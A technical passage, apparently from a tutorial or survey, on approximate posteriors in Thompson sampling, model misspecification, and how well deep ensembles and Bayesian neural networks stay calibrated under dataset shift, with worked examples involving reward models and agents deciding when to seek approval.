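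With an approximate posterior, the first bracket no longer averages to zero, so the agent's error about x* matters too. The agent may never pick x*, and then it never gets the data that would correct the error.

### Measuring the error in a posterior

Phan, Abbasi-Yadkori and Domke (2019), in *Thompson Sampling with Approximate Inference*, ask whether regret stays sublinear if the approximate posterior always stays within a fixed distance of the exact one. They measure distance with the α-divergence. (This α has nothing to do with the guardrail's threshold in the last section.) For an exact posterior P with density p and an approximate posterior Q with density q, it is

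D_α(P, Q) = (1 − ∫ p(x)^α q(x)^(1−α) dx) / (α(1 − α))

Two limits of this formula are versions of the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

- As α approaches 1, it becomes KL(P, Q), the average of log(p/q) over P. This is large when Q almost rules out something that P considers likely.
- As α approaches 0, it becomes KL(Q, P), the average of log(q/p) over Q. This is large when Q takes seriously something that P almost rules out.

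Variational inference fits a simple distribution Q to the posterior P, usually by minimising KL(Q, P). If the posterior has two peaks, the fit tends to cover only the larger one. Minimising an α-divergence with a large α instead spreads the fit over both. The choice of α therefore affects how much the agent explores.

### Posteriors that are too wide or too narrow

In an example from Phan and colleagues, arm 1 has a mean reward of 0.6 and arm 2 has 0.5, both with a standard deviation of 0.2. The prior wrongly favours arm 2, with means of 0.1 for arm 1 and 0.9 for arm 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5 for each.

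They compared exact sampling with two approximations that have the correct means but the wrong spread. The wide one multiplies the posterior's covariance by 4.5², which gives KL(P, Q) of about 2. The narrow one multiplies it by 0.3², which gives KL(Q, P) of about 1.5. Over 1,000 simulations of 100 rounds, both had higher average regret than exact sampling. The chance of picking arm 1, the better arm, at three points shows why:

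| Situation | Exact | Wide | Narrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| First round | 13% | 40% | 0.008% |
| Agent knows arm 2's average and has never tried arm 1 | 21% | 43% | 0.4% |
| Agent has tried each arm 25 times, with typical results | 95% | 64% | almost 100% |

The wide sampler explores too much, because it still picks the worse arm in about a third of rounds after learning which arm is better. The narrow sampler explores too little. In the second situation it tries arm 1 about once in 260 rounds, so it will probably not discover within 100 rounds that arm 1 is better.

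The harm from both approximations is limited, because the wide one still narrows as data accumulate and an agent using the narrow one never stops trying arm 1 altogether. Phan and colleagues' first two theorems concern approximations that lack these properties but stay close to the exact posterior.

### An error that never fades

Theorem 1 shows that for every α above 0 and any permitted error, however small, there is an approximation within that error that makes the agent choose the worse of two arms with at least some constant positive probability in every round. Regret is then linear, even if the agent uses this approximation in only a tenth of the rounds and a perfect policy in the rest.

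To prove this, Phan and colleagues take the exact posterior, divide its density by a number r slightly above 1 wherever arm 1 is better, and move the probability this removes to where arm 2 is better. The agent then picks arm 1, the correct arm, with probability at most 1/r. At α = 1, the error is at most log r, so with an error of ε the agent can pick the wrong arm in a fraction 1 − e^(−ε) of rounds. For ε = 0.05, that is 4.9% of rounds, however much data the agent has.

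The reason is that KL(P, Q) averages over the exact posterior, so it hardly registers probability that Q adds where P has almost none. The following table shows both divergences for an approximation that always gives arm 2 a 5% chance of being the best, while the exact posterior becomes ever surer that it is not:

| Exact probability that arm 2 is best | KL(P, Q) | KL(Q, P) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.046 | 0.15 |
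| 0.000001 | 0.051 | 0.49 |
| 0.000000000001 | 0.051 | 1.18 |

KL(P, Q) levels off, so a fixed limit on it permits this error forever, whereas limiting KL(Q, P) eventually rules the error out because KL(Q, P) grows past any fixed limit.

### An arm that the agent never tries

A limit on KL(Q, P) allows a different failure. In Theorem 2, which covers every α below 1, the approximation omits the part of the posterior in which arm 1 is better, so the agent picks arm 2 in every round.

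The data do not expose this, because the theorem's assumptions keep the deleted part from growing as evidence accumulates. The theorem assumes that the value of arm 2 and the difference between the arms are independent under the prior. For example, arm 2 might be an old advertisement and arm 1 a redesign that changes its click rate by some unknown amount. Showing the old advertisement provides information about its own click rate but not about the effect of the redesign. If the prior probability that arm 2 is better is z, the posterior probability stays at z, and KL(Q, P) stays at log(1/z).

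The error is log(1/z), which is only 0.105 when z is 0.9. It rises to 1.5, the error of the narrow approximation in the example above, when z is 0.22. An approximation with the same error could therefore permanently ignore an arm that has a 78% chance of being the better one under the prior.

Both theorems describe the worst case, and Phan and colleagues don't claim that every approximation with a small error behaves this way. But the theorems show that a small divergence alone does not make Thompson sampling reliable.

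### Forced exploration

To fix the second failure, the agent ignores its posterior in round t with a small probability p_t and instead picks an arm uniformly at random. The probability p_t must tend to 0, but slowly enough that its sum over all rounds is infinite. For example, p_t = 1/t gives about 10 forced choices in the first 10,000 rounds. This makes regret sublinear for any α of 0 or below, even if the permitted error is a very large constant (Theorem 3).

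The proof has two steps. First, a lemma by Russo (2016) shows that if the agent never stops trying any arm, the exact posterior becomes certain of which arm is best. Second, the approximation must become certain too. If it kept giving some worse arm a 5% chance of being best, its divergence from the exact posterior would grow without limit, as in the last column of the table, and would eventually exceed the permitted error.

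Phan and colleagues tested the remedy on the two-arm example and on a problem with 50 arms, 3,000 rounds and forced exploration at a rate of 50/t, which amounts to about 250 forced choices, or five per arm. The remedy reduced regret for the narrow approximation, for mean-field variational inference and for ensemble sampling, which draws from a small set of models (covered in a later section). Mean-field variational inference treats the arms as independent, which makes its posterior too narrow. If two arms have a correlation of 0.9, it estimates each arm's standard deviation at 44% of the true value.

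Forced exploration did not help the wide approximation. To find out why, Phan and colleagues fitted the approximation to data collected by an exact sampler and used the resulting posterior to choose arms. Regret barely changed, so the data collected under the wide approximation had been good enough, and the problem was how the approximation used them. The narrow approximation performed much better with the exact sampler's data, because the arms chosen under the narrow approximation had not produced adequate data.

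Theorem 3 gives no rate, so regret could be sublinear and still very large over any period that matters in practice. Huang, Lam and colleagues (2022) also object, in *Generalized Bayesian Upper Confidence Bound with Approximate Inference for Bandit Problems*, that the improvement comes mostly from the forced exploration rather than from Thompson sampling itself.

### How fast the error must shrink

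Another approach is to make the approximation more accurate as data accumulate. *On Thompson Sampling with Langevin Algorithms* (Mazumdar, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2020) gives an example of how fast this has to happen. Arm 1 has an average reward of 1 and arm 2 an average of 0. After n trials of arm 2, a sample from the approximation for that arm comes from the exact posterior with probability 1 − n^(−a) and otherwise equals 2. The total variation distance between the approximation and the exact posterior, which is the largest difference in the probability they give to any one event, is then at most n^(−a).

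When the agent draws the value 2, it almost always picks arm 2 and loses 1 unit. Since n can't exceed the number of rounds t, this happens with probability at least about t^(−a). Adding up these losses over T rounds gives regret of at least order T^(1−a). With a = 0, the error is constant and regret is linear, as in Theorem 1. Mazumdar and colleagues conclude that logarithmic regret requires an error that shrinks at least as fast as 1/n.

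In this example, a stray probability that shrinks as 1/n is still too large for logarithmic regret, because n counts only the trials of arm 2 and so grows much more slowly than t. If the probability is exactly 1/n, the agent waits about n rounds between trials, so it tries arm 2 about √(2T) times in T rounds. That is 141 times in 10,000 rounds, compared with about 10 if the probability were 1/t. Logarithmic regret requires the chance of a wildly wrong draw to fall exponentially with n, as it does under the exact posterior.

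Mazumdar and colleagues' own algorithm achieves this. It generates each draw by moving a parameter θ in small random steps:

θ ← θ + h∇log p(θ | data) + √(2h) × Gaussian noise

The gradient term pulls θ towards values that the posterior favours, and the noise stops it from settling at the peak. After enough steps, θ is approximately a random draw from the posterior. This is the Langevin algorithm, and three modifications fit it to Thompson sampling:

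- Each round starts from the previous round's draw. The posterior changes little between rounds, so a fixed number of steps is enough, and each step needs only a fixed number of data points.
- The step size h shrinks in proportion to 1/n, so the draws become more accurate as the posterior narrows.
- The algorithm adds extra noise to the final draw, which makes the distribution somewhat wider than the posterior. This gives the best arm a reasonable chance of recovering from a few unlucky early rewards.

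Mazumdar and colleagues prove that the probability of drawing a value far from the truth then falls exponentially with n, and that regret is logarithmic. *Rethinking Langevin Thompson Sampling from A Stochastic Approximation Perspective* (2025) lists later methods with competitive regret bounds, including some based on variational inference.

The proof assumes that the likelihood is strongly log-concave in θ, which means that it has a single peak and falls away steeply on every side. Neural networks violate this assumption because swapping two hidden units changes the weights but not the predictions, so the likelihood has many separate peaks. The theorem shows that an efficient approximation can be accurate enough, but it doesn't cover deep networks. A later section describes tests of Thompson sampling with neural posteriors.

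A network can also learn to produce the draws directly. Park, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Thompson Sampling using Prior-fitted Diffusion Transformers*, train such a network on synthetic problems whose best option they can calculate. The training loss targets the exact Thompson distribution if the network can represent any function. A trained network only approximates that distribution, and its error might be of either kind.

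### Limiting the error in both directions

Theorems 1 and 2 each limit only one kind of error. An agent avoids both failures if KL(P, Q) and KL(Q, P) both stay below a constant. The limit on KL(P, Q) stops the agent from ignoring an arm that might be the best. In the advertisement example with z = 0.9, if KL(P, Q) could not exceed 0.105, the agent would have to try the redesign in at least 1.6% of rounds. It would therefore keep learning, and the exact posterior would become certain of the better arm. The limit on KL(Q, P) would then make the approximation certain of that arm too, as in the proof of Theorem 3.

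Huang and colleagues use this idea to derive a bound with an explicit rate for the Bayesian upper confidence bound algorithm, a relative of Thompson sampling. The algorithm calculates a high quantile of each arm's posterior instead of drawing from it at random, and picks the arm with the highest quantile. The quantile might be the value that the arm has only a 1/t chance of exceeding. An arm with little data has a wide posterior and therefore a high quantile, so the agent tries it.

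An approximate posterior can shift these quantiles. Suppose it gives a worse arm a 1/t probability of having a very high value. A limit of ε on KL(Q, P) permits this even if the exact probability is as low as roughly e^(−εt). The agent may then need a number of trials proportional to t before the exact posterior is narrow enough to rule out the error, and regret could be linear. Huang and colleagues therefore use a less extreme quantile, which is exceeded with probability about 1/√t. This reduces the number of wasted trials to order √t. Lowering the quantile further would make the agent too likely to underrate the best arm.

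With this change, they prove that regret is at most of order √T times a power of log T, under four conditions:

- Rewards are either 0 or 1, and the prior for each arm is uniform.
- KL(P, Q) stays below a constant for every arm in every round.
- KL(Q, P) does too.
- The approximate posterior gives some probability to every possible average reward.

The constant bounding the approximation error can be arbitrarily large. No fixed bound lets the approximation swap the two arms' posteriors for long, because the divergence between the exact posteriors grows without limit as they narrow around different values. If only KL(P, Q) is bounded, both this algorithm and Thompson sampling can have linear regret, as Huang and colleagues show with constructed examples.

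Huang et al. originally conjectured that approximate inference rules out the optimal logarithmic regret rate. The final version of their paper, *Optimal Regret Is Achievable with Bounded Approximate Inference Error* (2023), shows that an enhanced version of the algorithm can achieve it. *Bayesian Bandit Algorithms with Approximate Inference in Stochastic Linear Bandits* (2024) extends the approach to Thompson sampling itself, in problems where the average reward is a weighted sum of d known features. If two suitable α-divergences stay bounded, regret is at most of order d^(3/2)√T, ignoring logarithmic factors, the same rate as with the exact posterior.

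These results make approximate Thompson sampling look much less fragile than Theorems 1 and 2 do. But their conditions are hard to check, because calculating either divergence requires the exact posterior. A small ensemble is also likely to violate one of the conditions. If all five networks in an ensemble prefer arm 2, the agent assigns zero probability to arm 1 being the best. If that probability is above zero under the exact posterior, KL(P, Q) for the choice of arm is infinite.

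### Exact updating on the wrong models

All of these results assume that the agent's hypotheses include the true model and that only its inference is approximate. Dai, Chen and Qian (2026), in *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification*, study the opposite case, in which a Thompson sampler's inference is exact but none of its models is true.

One of their examples is a firm that learns about demand while setting prices. Suppose it considers two models. Model A predicts sales of 12 minus the price, and model B predicts 8 minus the price. The firm charges the price that maximizes revenue under the model it draws, which is 6 for A and 4 for B. In both models, raising the price by 1 loses one sale, but buyers might really be more sensitive (losing 1.5 sales) or less (losing 0.5).

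| Price | A predicts | B predicts | True sales, more sensitive buyers | True sales, less sensitive buyers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 | 2 | 3.5 | 4.5 |
| 4 | 8 | 4 | 6.5 | 5.5 |

With more sensitive buyers, charging 6 produces sales closer to B's prediction, and charging 4 produces sales closer to A's. The firm therefore collects evidence against whichever model it acts on. Dai and colleagues call this regime self-defeating and prove that the posterior never settles, so the firm switches between prices forever. In this example, it charges each price half the time in the long run. A price of 4 earns 26 on average and a price of 6 earns 21, so the firm earns 2.5 less per round than if it always charged 4.

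When buyers are less sensitive to price, acting on either model produces data that favour that model. The posterior therefore converges on one of them, and early chance results determine which. Starting from equal probabilities, the firm has a 50% chance of settling on a price of 4, which earns 22 per round, when a price of 6 would earn 27. The data it collects at 4 keep confirming its model, so it continues to lose 5 per round.

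In the third regime, one model fits better at both prices, and the posterior concentrates on it. Dai and colleagues list zero average regret for this regime, but that assumes the model predicts higher earnings at the price that actually earns more. If true sales to the more sensitive buyers were 1 higher at both prices, model A would fit better at both. The firm would then settle on a price of 6 and earn 27, when a price of 4 would earn 30.

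Forced exploration doesn't solve the problem in any of the three regimes. In the self-defeating regime, the firm already tries both prices forever. In the other two, if the share of random prices shrinks toward zero, they add too little evidence to outweigh the data from the price the firm usually charges. The firm could find the better price without either model by comparing its average revenue at 6 and at 4. That works with two prices, but an agent with thousands of options needs a model to generalise from the ones it has tried.

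A designer who sees linear regret needs to know its cause. More exploration or a better approximation can help if the agent's hypotheses include the truth, but otherwise even an exact posterior could leave the agent losing the same amount in every round.

### The cost of trying everything

Forced exploration also makes the agent choose actions it believes are bad. If the agent explores at random with probability 1/t in round t, it makes about ten random choices in 10,000 rounds. In an advertisement test, these waste a few showings. But if the agent runs a chemical plant with ten pressure settings, one of which bursts the tank, it has a 63% chance of choosing that setting at random at least once, even if its posterior correctly rules out the setting in every round.

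A slower schedule delays the accident but does not prevent it, because Theorem 3 requires the probabilities of forced exploration to sum to infinity, and this condition guarantees that the agent will eventually try every setting. Regret bounds also assume that a bad choice loses only one round's reward and leaves the same arms available in the next round, which is false if the choice bursts the tank.

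Exact Thompson sampling has a similar weakness. In the last section's example, raising the pressure was the best action under the steady and wear models, which had a combined probability of 97%. A Thompson sampler would therefore raise the pressure with 97% probability in the first round. It would leave the pressure alone with only 3% probability, matching the 3% chance of a rupture, even if a rupture were a thousand times worse.

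A designer could forbid the dangerous settings and let the agent explore the rest. Russo's lemma implies that the agent will then never be certain that the forbidden settings are worse, but it can still learn which of the permitted ones is best. Forbidding the dangerous settings requires someone to know in advance which ones they are. Otherwise, the agent needs a mentor like the one in Cohen and Hutter's design, who can judge an action before anyone tries it.

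## Deep ensembles under dataset shift

The designs in the preceding sections assume the agent has a posterior. The simplest substitute in deep learning is a deep ensemble. An ensemble helps the agent only if the networks in it disagree about inputs unlike their training data, because that is where they are most likely to be wrong.

### The recipe

Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, proposed training several networks (five by default) that differ only in their random initial weights and the order of their training data. Each network minimises a proper scoring rule, a loss whose average is lowest when the predicted probabilities match the true ones. For classification, the ensemble's prediction is the average of its members' probabilities.

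For regression, each network outputs a mean and a variance. If two networks predict means of 1 and 3, each with a variance of 0.5, the ensemble predicts a mean of 2 with a variance of 1.5. As in the first section's decomposition, 0.5 of this is the average of the members' variances, and the other 1 is the variance of their means, which is the epistemic part.

Older ensembles of decision trees train each member on its own random sample of the data, drawn with replacement. Each sample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples, and Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that training on such samples made their networks worse. They therefore trained every member on the full dataset, so all members fit the same labels, including any wrong ones.

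### What the disagreement measures in a linear model

In a linear model with more weights than training examples, one can calculate the disagreement exactly. Let the score of an input x be w·x, and let training minimise the squared error by gradient descent. With step size η, each step is

w ← w − η Σ (w·xₙ − yₙ) xₙ

Every change to w is therefore a linear combination of the training inputs xₙ, so the part of w orthogonal to all of them never changes. If the inputs are linearly independent, training can reduce the error to zero, and only one value of the remaining part of w does so. All ensemble members reach that value, but each keeps its own initial weights in the orthogonal directions. *Variational Deep Learning via Implicit Regularization* (Wenger, Coker and colleagues, 2025) describes the same behaviour as a bias of gradient descent towards solutions close to the initial weights.

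Write x⊥ for the part of x that is orthogonal to the training inputs. If each initial weight is an independent draw with mean 0 and variance s², the variance of the members' scores is

Var[f(x)] = s²‖x⊥‖²

Suppose a reward model scores answers by three features: detail, jargon and whether the answer is formatted as code. Its two training examples are an answer with features (1, 0, 0) and a score of 2, and one with features (1, 1, 0) and a score of 1. Every ensemble member learns a weight of 2 for detail and −1 for jargon, but keeps its initial weight for code. With s = 0.5, the members' scores for an answer with features (1, 0, 1) have a standard deviation of 0.5. For an answer with features (10, 0, 0), which is ten times as detailed as either example, every member gives exactly 20. The ensemble's uncertainty about this answer is zero because the answer lies along a direction that the data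 covered, and its distance along that direction has no effect.

Bayes' rule gives the same distribution if the prior on each weight is an independent Gaussian with variance s² and the labels contain no noise. The random initialisation therefore acts as an unstated prior. Developers choose its scale to make training work, not to express a belief about rewards. Halving s would halve the disagreement about code without changing any prediction for answers like the training examples, so developers can't use a test set of such answers to tell which value of s is right.

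Real labels contain noise, and the ensemble doesn't account for it. Suppose the answer with features (1, 0, 0) were the only example, and its label had a noise standard deviation of 1. Bayes' rule with the same prior would give the weight on detail a standard deviation of 0.45, and the score of the very detailed answer a standard deviation of 4.5. The ensemble's members would still all give that answer the same score. *Confident Neural Network Regression with Bootstrapped Deep Ensembles* (2022) measured the missing variance by training 50 networks on the same targets and 50 on targets with fresh noise. With fewer than 5,000 data points, noise in the targets caused most of the total variance. Adding random noise to each member's targets can restore the missing variance, as a later section explains.

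When a reward model is trained with the Bradley-Terry loss, the gradient is a combination of the differences between the two answers in each comparison, so a feature on which the paired answers never differ keeps its initial weight. Weight decay, which pulls all weights towards zero during training, also shrinks the orthogonal part. In the linear model, enough weight decay removes all disagreement about unfamiliar inputs.

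### From linear models to wide networks

*Bayesian Deep Ensembles via the Neural Tangent Kernel* (He, Lakshminarayanan and Teh, 2020) extends this analysis to very wide networks, which behave during training as if they were linear in their weights. Each trained member's output at x is the sum of a fixed prediction shared by all members and the part of its own initial random function that the training inputs did not determine.

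In a deep network, unlike in the linear model, this spread is not a posterior under any Gaussian-process prior. One function, called a kernel, describes how the initial outputs at different inputs vary together, and a second kernel describes how training on one input changes the output at another. The two match in the linear model, but in a deep network the second includes contributions from every layer, while the first reflects only the last layer. He et al. add a fixed random function to each member to supply the missing variance. In the limit of infinite width, the members are then exact posterior samples, and their predictions are more conservative than a standard ensemble's.

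*Deep Ensembles Secretly Perform Empirical Bayes* (2025) argues instead that ensembles perform exact posterior averaging under a prior fitted to the data. Even if this is right, it offers little help to an agent that must take seriously the untested possibility of a disaster, because nothing in the fitting makes the prior include hypotheses that aren't needed to explain the data.

### Calibration on corrupted data

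In 2017, Guo and colleagues measured an expected calibration error (ECE) of 16.5% for a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, compared with 4.9% for a 5-layer network of an older design. They traced the overconfidence partly to capacity, because a network that already classifies nearly all of its training examples correctly can still lower its loss by becoming more confident.

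Their remedy, temperature scaling, divides the network's outputs by a constant T before converting them to probabilities. With two classes and a gap of 3 between the outputs, T = 2 reduces confidence from 95% to 82%. On the 110-layer network, the method cut ECE to 1.3%. But developers choose T on held-out data, and the method assumes the test data come from the same distribution.

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, tested what happens when that assumption fails. For images, they took networks trained on CIFAR-10 (ten classes) and ImageNet (a thousand) and applied 16 kinds of corruption, such as blur, at five levels of intensity. They compared single networks, temperature scaling, ensembles of ten and several approximate Bayesian methods. One of these was dropout, which repeats a prediction with different units switched off at random. Calibration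 worsened with increasing shift for every method. The following table shows quartiles of ECE over all the corrupted versions:

| | CIFAR-10: lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile | ImageNet: lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.057 | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.057 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.022 | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.031 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
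| Dropout | 0.021 | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.017 | 0.043 | 0.109 |
| Ensemble | 0.031 | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.022 | 0.032 | 0.053 |

On the easiest CIFAR-10 corruptions, temperature scaling was slightly better than the ensemble, but this advantage disappeared on harder ones. The ensemble held up best, although its error more than tripled between the lower and upper quartiles. Most of the benefit came from the first five networks.

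The ensemble's advantage did not extend to every kind of data. Ovadia and colleagues also trained networks to predict clicks on ads and shifted the inputs by replacing some categories with random ones. The ensemble's median ECE was 0.100, compared with 0.097 for the single network and 0.085 for dropout.

In a test on bacterial DNA, the inputs included classes that were absent from the training data, so every prediction for those classes was wrong. Ensembles again did best, but fewer than 65% of their predictions made with at least 90% confidence were correct. An agent that stops asking for approval at a confidence of 0.947, as in the off-switch example, could not safely rely on such probabilities.

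### An ensemble or one larger network

An ensemble of five networks has five times as many weights as one of its members, so some of its advantage might come from size. Ovadia and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 by doubling the number of filters in a single network. The change did not improve the network's calibration or accuracy under medium or strong shifts.

Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, reached a different conclusion by comparing models with similar accuracy on ordinary data. An ensemble of four ResNet-18 networks and a single wider network had nearly identical prediction errors on CIFAR-10 and on a newly collected test set, where both did worse. The two approaches also tended to improve on a single ResNet-18 for the same images, with a correlation between their per-image improvements of 0.81 on the original test set and 0.76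 on the new one.

Abe and colleagues also compared ensembles with 137 individual CIFAR-10 networks and 78 ImageNet networks. Performance on ordinary data predicted performance on shifted data, and the ensembles followed the same trend as single networks. This could explain why Ovadia and colleagues' control failed, because a network with twice the filters may still have been less accurate than an ensemble of ten. ECE didn't show a clear trend, so Abe and colleagues measured calibration with a related metric that squares the gaps between confidence and accuracy.

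Ensembles disagree more about shifted images than about ordinary ones, but the individual members are also less confident about the shifted ones. When Abe and colleagues compared ordinary and shifted images on which the members had the same average confidence, the disagreement was almost identical. This is their most damaging result for agents that rely on disagreement. They show that samples from an exact posterior would disagree more about the shifted images, and conclude that one shouldn't treat ensemble members as true posterior samples.

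In the first section's example, disagreement between ensemble members distinguished an unfamiliar legal argument from an answer that split annotators. Abe and colleagues found that disagreement in their ensembles did not separate unfamiliar inputs from ambiguous ones. But the shifted images the researchers tested mostly showed the same kinds of object as the training data, so stranger inputs might still produce extra disagreement.

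Disagreement between networks reliably measures how much averaging their predictions reduces squared error, but not how wrong the average itself may be. Suppose two networks give probabilities of 0.95 and 0.25 that an annotator will prefer an answer, for an average of 0.6. If she prefers it, the networks' mean squared error is 0.2825, and the squared error of the average prediction is 0.16. If she doesn't, the two figures are 0.4825 and 0.36. The difference is 0.1225 in both cases, which is exactly the variance of the two predictions.

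Some theory supports replacing ensembles with larger models. *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization* (Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss, 2024) proves that, for regression on fixed random features, an infinite ensemble of overparameterised models makes the same predictions as one infinitely wide model. *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (2024) suggests that a wide network may already behave like an average of many smaller ones. If each ensemble member acted like an average of ten independent networks, the variance between members would fall to a tenth. Ensembles of larger networks could then show less disagreement simply because their members are larger.

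### Errors that models share

Even models from different companies share many errors, which their disagreement can't reveal. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. The rate was substantially higher for more accurate models, and for models with the same developer or base architecture. Members of a deep ensemble share an architecture and all their training data.

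*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, and removing questions whose answers might have leaked into the training data didn't lower it. The paper gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Some correlation is unavoidable, because a surprising outcome gives every forecaster an error in the same direction.

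If three forecasts have equally large errors with a correlation of 0.77, averaging them reduces the error variance by only 15%, compared with 53% at a correlation of 0.2. The spread between the forecasts also understates their error, because the expected variance among the three is only 23% of the variance of a single forecast's error. A pessimistic agent that used the lowest of the three forecasts would get little protection from errors that all three share.

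### Large pretrained models

Training several complete language models is too expensive for most developers. *Bayesian-LoRA* (2026) puts the peak memory for training a deep ensemble at about three times that of a single model, and calls this prohibitive for models with 30 billion parameters or more. The cheaper alternative is an ensemble of low-rank adapters (LoRA). Each member keeps the pretrained weight matrix W₀ frozen and learns only a small correction:

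Wₘ = W₀ + BₘAₘ

The matrices Bₘ and Aₘ are narrow, so a rank-8 adapter for a 4,096 × 4,096 weight matrix has about 66,000 parameters instead of 16.8 million. *Uncertainty-Aware Adaptation of Large Language Models for Protein-Protein Interaction Analysis* (2025) trains such adapters independently and averages their predictions. *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs* (2026) uses an ensemble of five rank-8 adapters that differ only in their random seeds, each trained for one pass over the data.

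The linear derivation gives a reason to worry about this design, because the spread in the linear model came from differences between the members' initial functions. Developers usually set B to zero at the start, so every member begins as the same pretrained model and those differences are absent. The members can still drift apart through the random values of A and the order of the data. But wherever fine-tuning leaves the pretrained model's output unchanged, all members have the same output, including any error in it.

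The best evidence for adapter ensembles under shift comes from crop images. *ST-LoRA* (2026) compared an adapter ensemble with an ensemble of fully trained networks for outlining objects in these images. The adapter ensemble kept a lower ECE as the shift grew, but its accuracy was 3–5% lower. Both kinds of ensemble worked better when their members trained on differently altered versions of the images. Members that differed only through random variation in training were less robust, which suggests that such variation alone does not provide enough diversity.

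Recent tests of larger models support several of the older findings:

- **Overconfidence.** *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compared six language models before and after instruction tuning, the training that teaches a model to follow requests. Tuning raised accuracy by 3.7 percentage points and ECE by 13.1, and the standard chat format added another 2.7 to ECE. Guo and colleagues blamed capacity for overconfidence, whereas here the main cause was fine-tuning.
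- **Growth with shift.** *Bayesian Sparse Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Model Uncertainty Estimation* (2026) reports results for C-LoRA, a Bayesian adapter method, on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. ECE was 6.5% on the kind of science questions used for fine-tuning and about the same on similar ones, but 26% on chemistry and 30% on physics. Accuracy in physics was 40%, so if all the error was overconfidence, the model's average confidence was about 70%.
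- **Failure of temperature scaling.** *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested pretrained models on satellite images with artificial clouds. At moderate cloud cover, temperature scaling changed the average ECE from 0.400 to 0.403 for models pretrained on such imagery, and from 0.241 to 0.251 for general-purpose ones. Deep ensembles improved calibration, but only partly.

The advantage of ensembles over single networks also persists. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025) found that ensembles of three were better calibrated under shift than their members, both for classifiers trained from scratch and for fine-tuned pretrained models. *Quantifying the Uncertainty of Foundation Models with Singular Value Ensembles* (2026) still treats deep ensembles as the gold standard for fine-tuned models. But the 2025 result doesn't answer the question raised by Abe and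 colleagues, who accept that ensembles outperform their members and ask whether a larger model would do as well.

Developers can also train a single model to report better probabilities. *CALIBER* (2026) trained language models of 7 and 30 billion parameters to do this on mathematics problems. The models' stated confidence also became better calibrated on two sets of questions from other fields, although substantial errors remained.

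Another approach deliberately creates disagreement where the data don't constrain the model. *Perturb and Correct* (Quint, 2026) starts from one trained network, randomly perturbs a hidden layer, and then adjusts the next layer by least squares so that the outputs on a calibration set barely change. Repeating this produces networks that agree on familiar data but can differ elsewhere, with much less computation than training a deep ensemble. The method does explicitly what the linear model does implicitly, and the size of the perturbation plays the role of s. A designer still has to choose that size, because the perturbed networks fit the calibration data about equally well.

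## Bayesian neural networks compared with long-run sampling

The disagreement within a deep ensemble comes partly from random initial weights, which are not chosen to represent prior beliefs. A Bayesian neural network starts from an explicit prior over the weights and updates it on the data. Exact updating would give an agent the posterior that its design assumes, but researchers can only approximate that posterior, and the most careful approximation so far did worse than an ensemble on unfamiliar inputs.

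### The posterior over weights

Let w stand for all the weights of a network and D for the training data. Bayes' rule gives

p(w | D) = p(D | w) p(w) / ∫ p(D | w′) p(w′) dw′

To predict a label y for a new input x, one averages the predictions of all possible networks, weighting each by its posterior probability. This is the Bayesian model average:

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, w) p(w | D) dw

For any single setting of the weights, p(D | w) p(w) is easy to calculate, but the integrals are hard to compute because they run over every setting. With a grid of only ten values per weight, a network of 100 weights would need 10^100 evaluations, and even small image classifiers have hundreds of thousands of weights.

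Ordinary training with weight decay avoids the integrals by looking for the single most probable setting of the weights, the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate. Weight decay acts as a Gaussian prior centred on zero.

### Cheap approximations

Mean-field variational inference gives each weight its own Gaussian distribution, independent of the others. Training adjusts the means and variances of this distribution Q to maximise

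E_Q[log p(D | w)] − KL(Q, prior)

The first term is higher when the sampled networks fit the data, and the second penalises moving away from the prior. Maximising their sum is equivalent to minimising KL(Q, P), where P is the exact posterior. As in the bandit problems, the fitted Q ignores correlations and covers only one peak.

Suppose a reward model scores answers by detail and length, which nearly always rise together in the training data. The data then determine the sum of the two weights but reveal little about the difference. If each weight has a posterior variance of 1 and their correlation is −0.9, the mean-field fit gives each a variance of 0.19. The variance of the score is then:

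| Change in the answer | Exact posterior | Mean-field |
|---|---|---|
| One unit more detail and one unit longer (familiar) | 0.20 | 0.38 |
| One unit more detail and one unit shorter (unfamiliar) | 3.80 | 0.38 |

*Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance* (2026) shows that variational inference, which has a reputation for underestimating uncertainty, can also overestimate it. In this example, it overestimates uncertainty for familiar answers, where an agent would merely ask too often, and underestimates it for unfamiliar ones, where the agent most needs to ask.

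Monte Carlo dropout measures uncertainty by the spread of predictions made with different units switched off. *Deep Bayesian Bandits Showdown* (Riquelme, Tucker and Snoek, 2018) notes that dropout can be interpreted as optimising a variational objective. But the developer sets the dropout probability, and the spread need not shrink as data accumulate. Suppose an output equals w·a, where a is the activity of one unit, and dropout sets a to zero half the time and doubles it otherwise. The standard deviation of the output is then |w·a|, however many examples were used to fit w. Under the exact posterior, the standard deviation would shrink roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of examples.

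The Laplace approximation trains the network to a peak of the posterior and fits a Gaussian there, with a width set by the curvature. It misses everything further away, including other peaks and long tails. Suppose an advertisement has 1 click in 40 showings and a uniform prior on its click rate. The peak is at 2.5%, and the curvature there gives a standard deviation of about 2.5%. The probability that the true rate exceeds 7.5% is 2% under this Gaussian but 18% under the exact posterior. A Thompson sampler using the Gaussian would stop showing a promising advertisement too early.

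### Hamiltonian Monte Carlo

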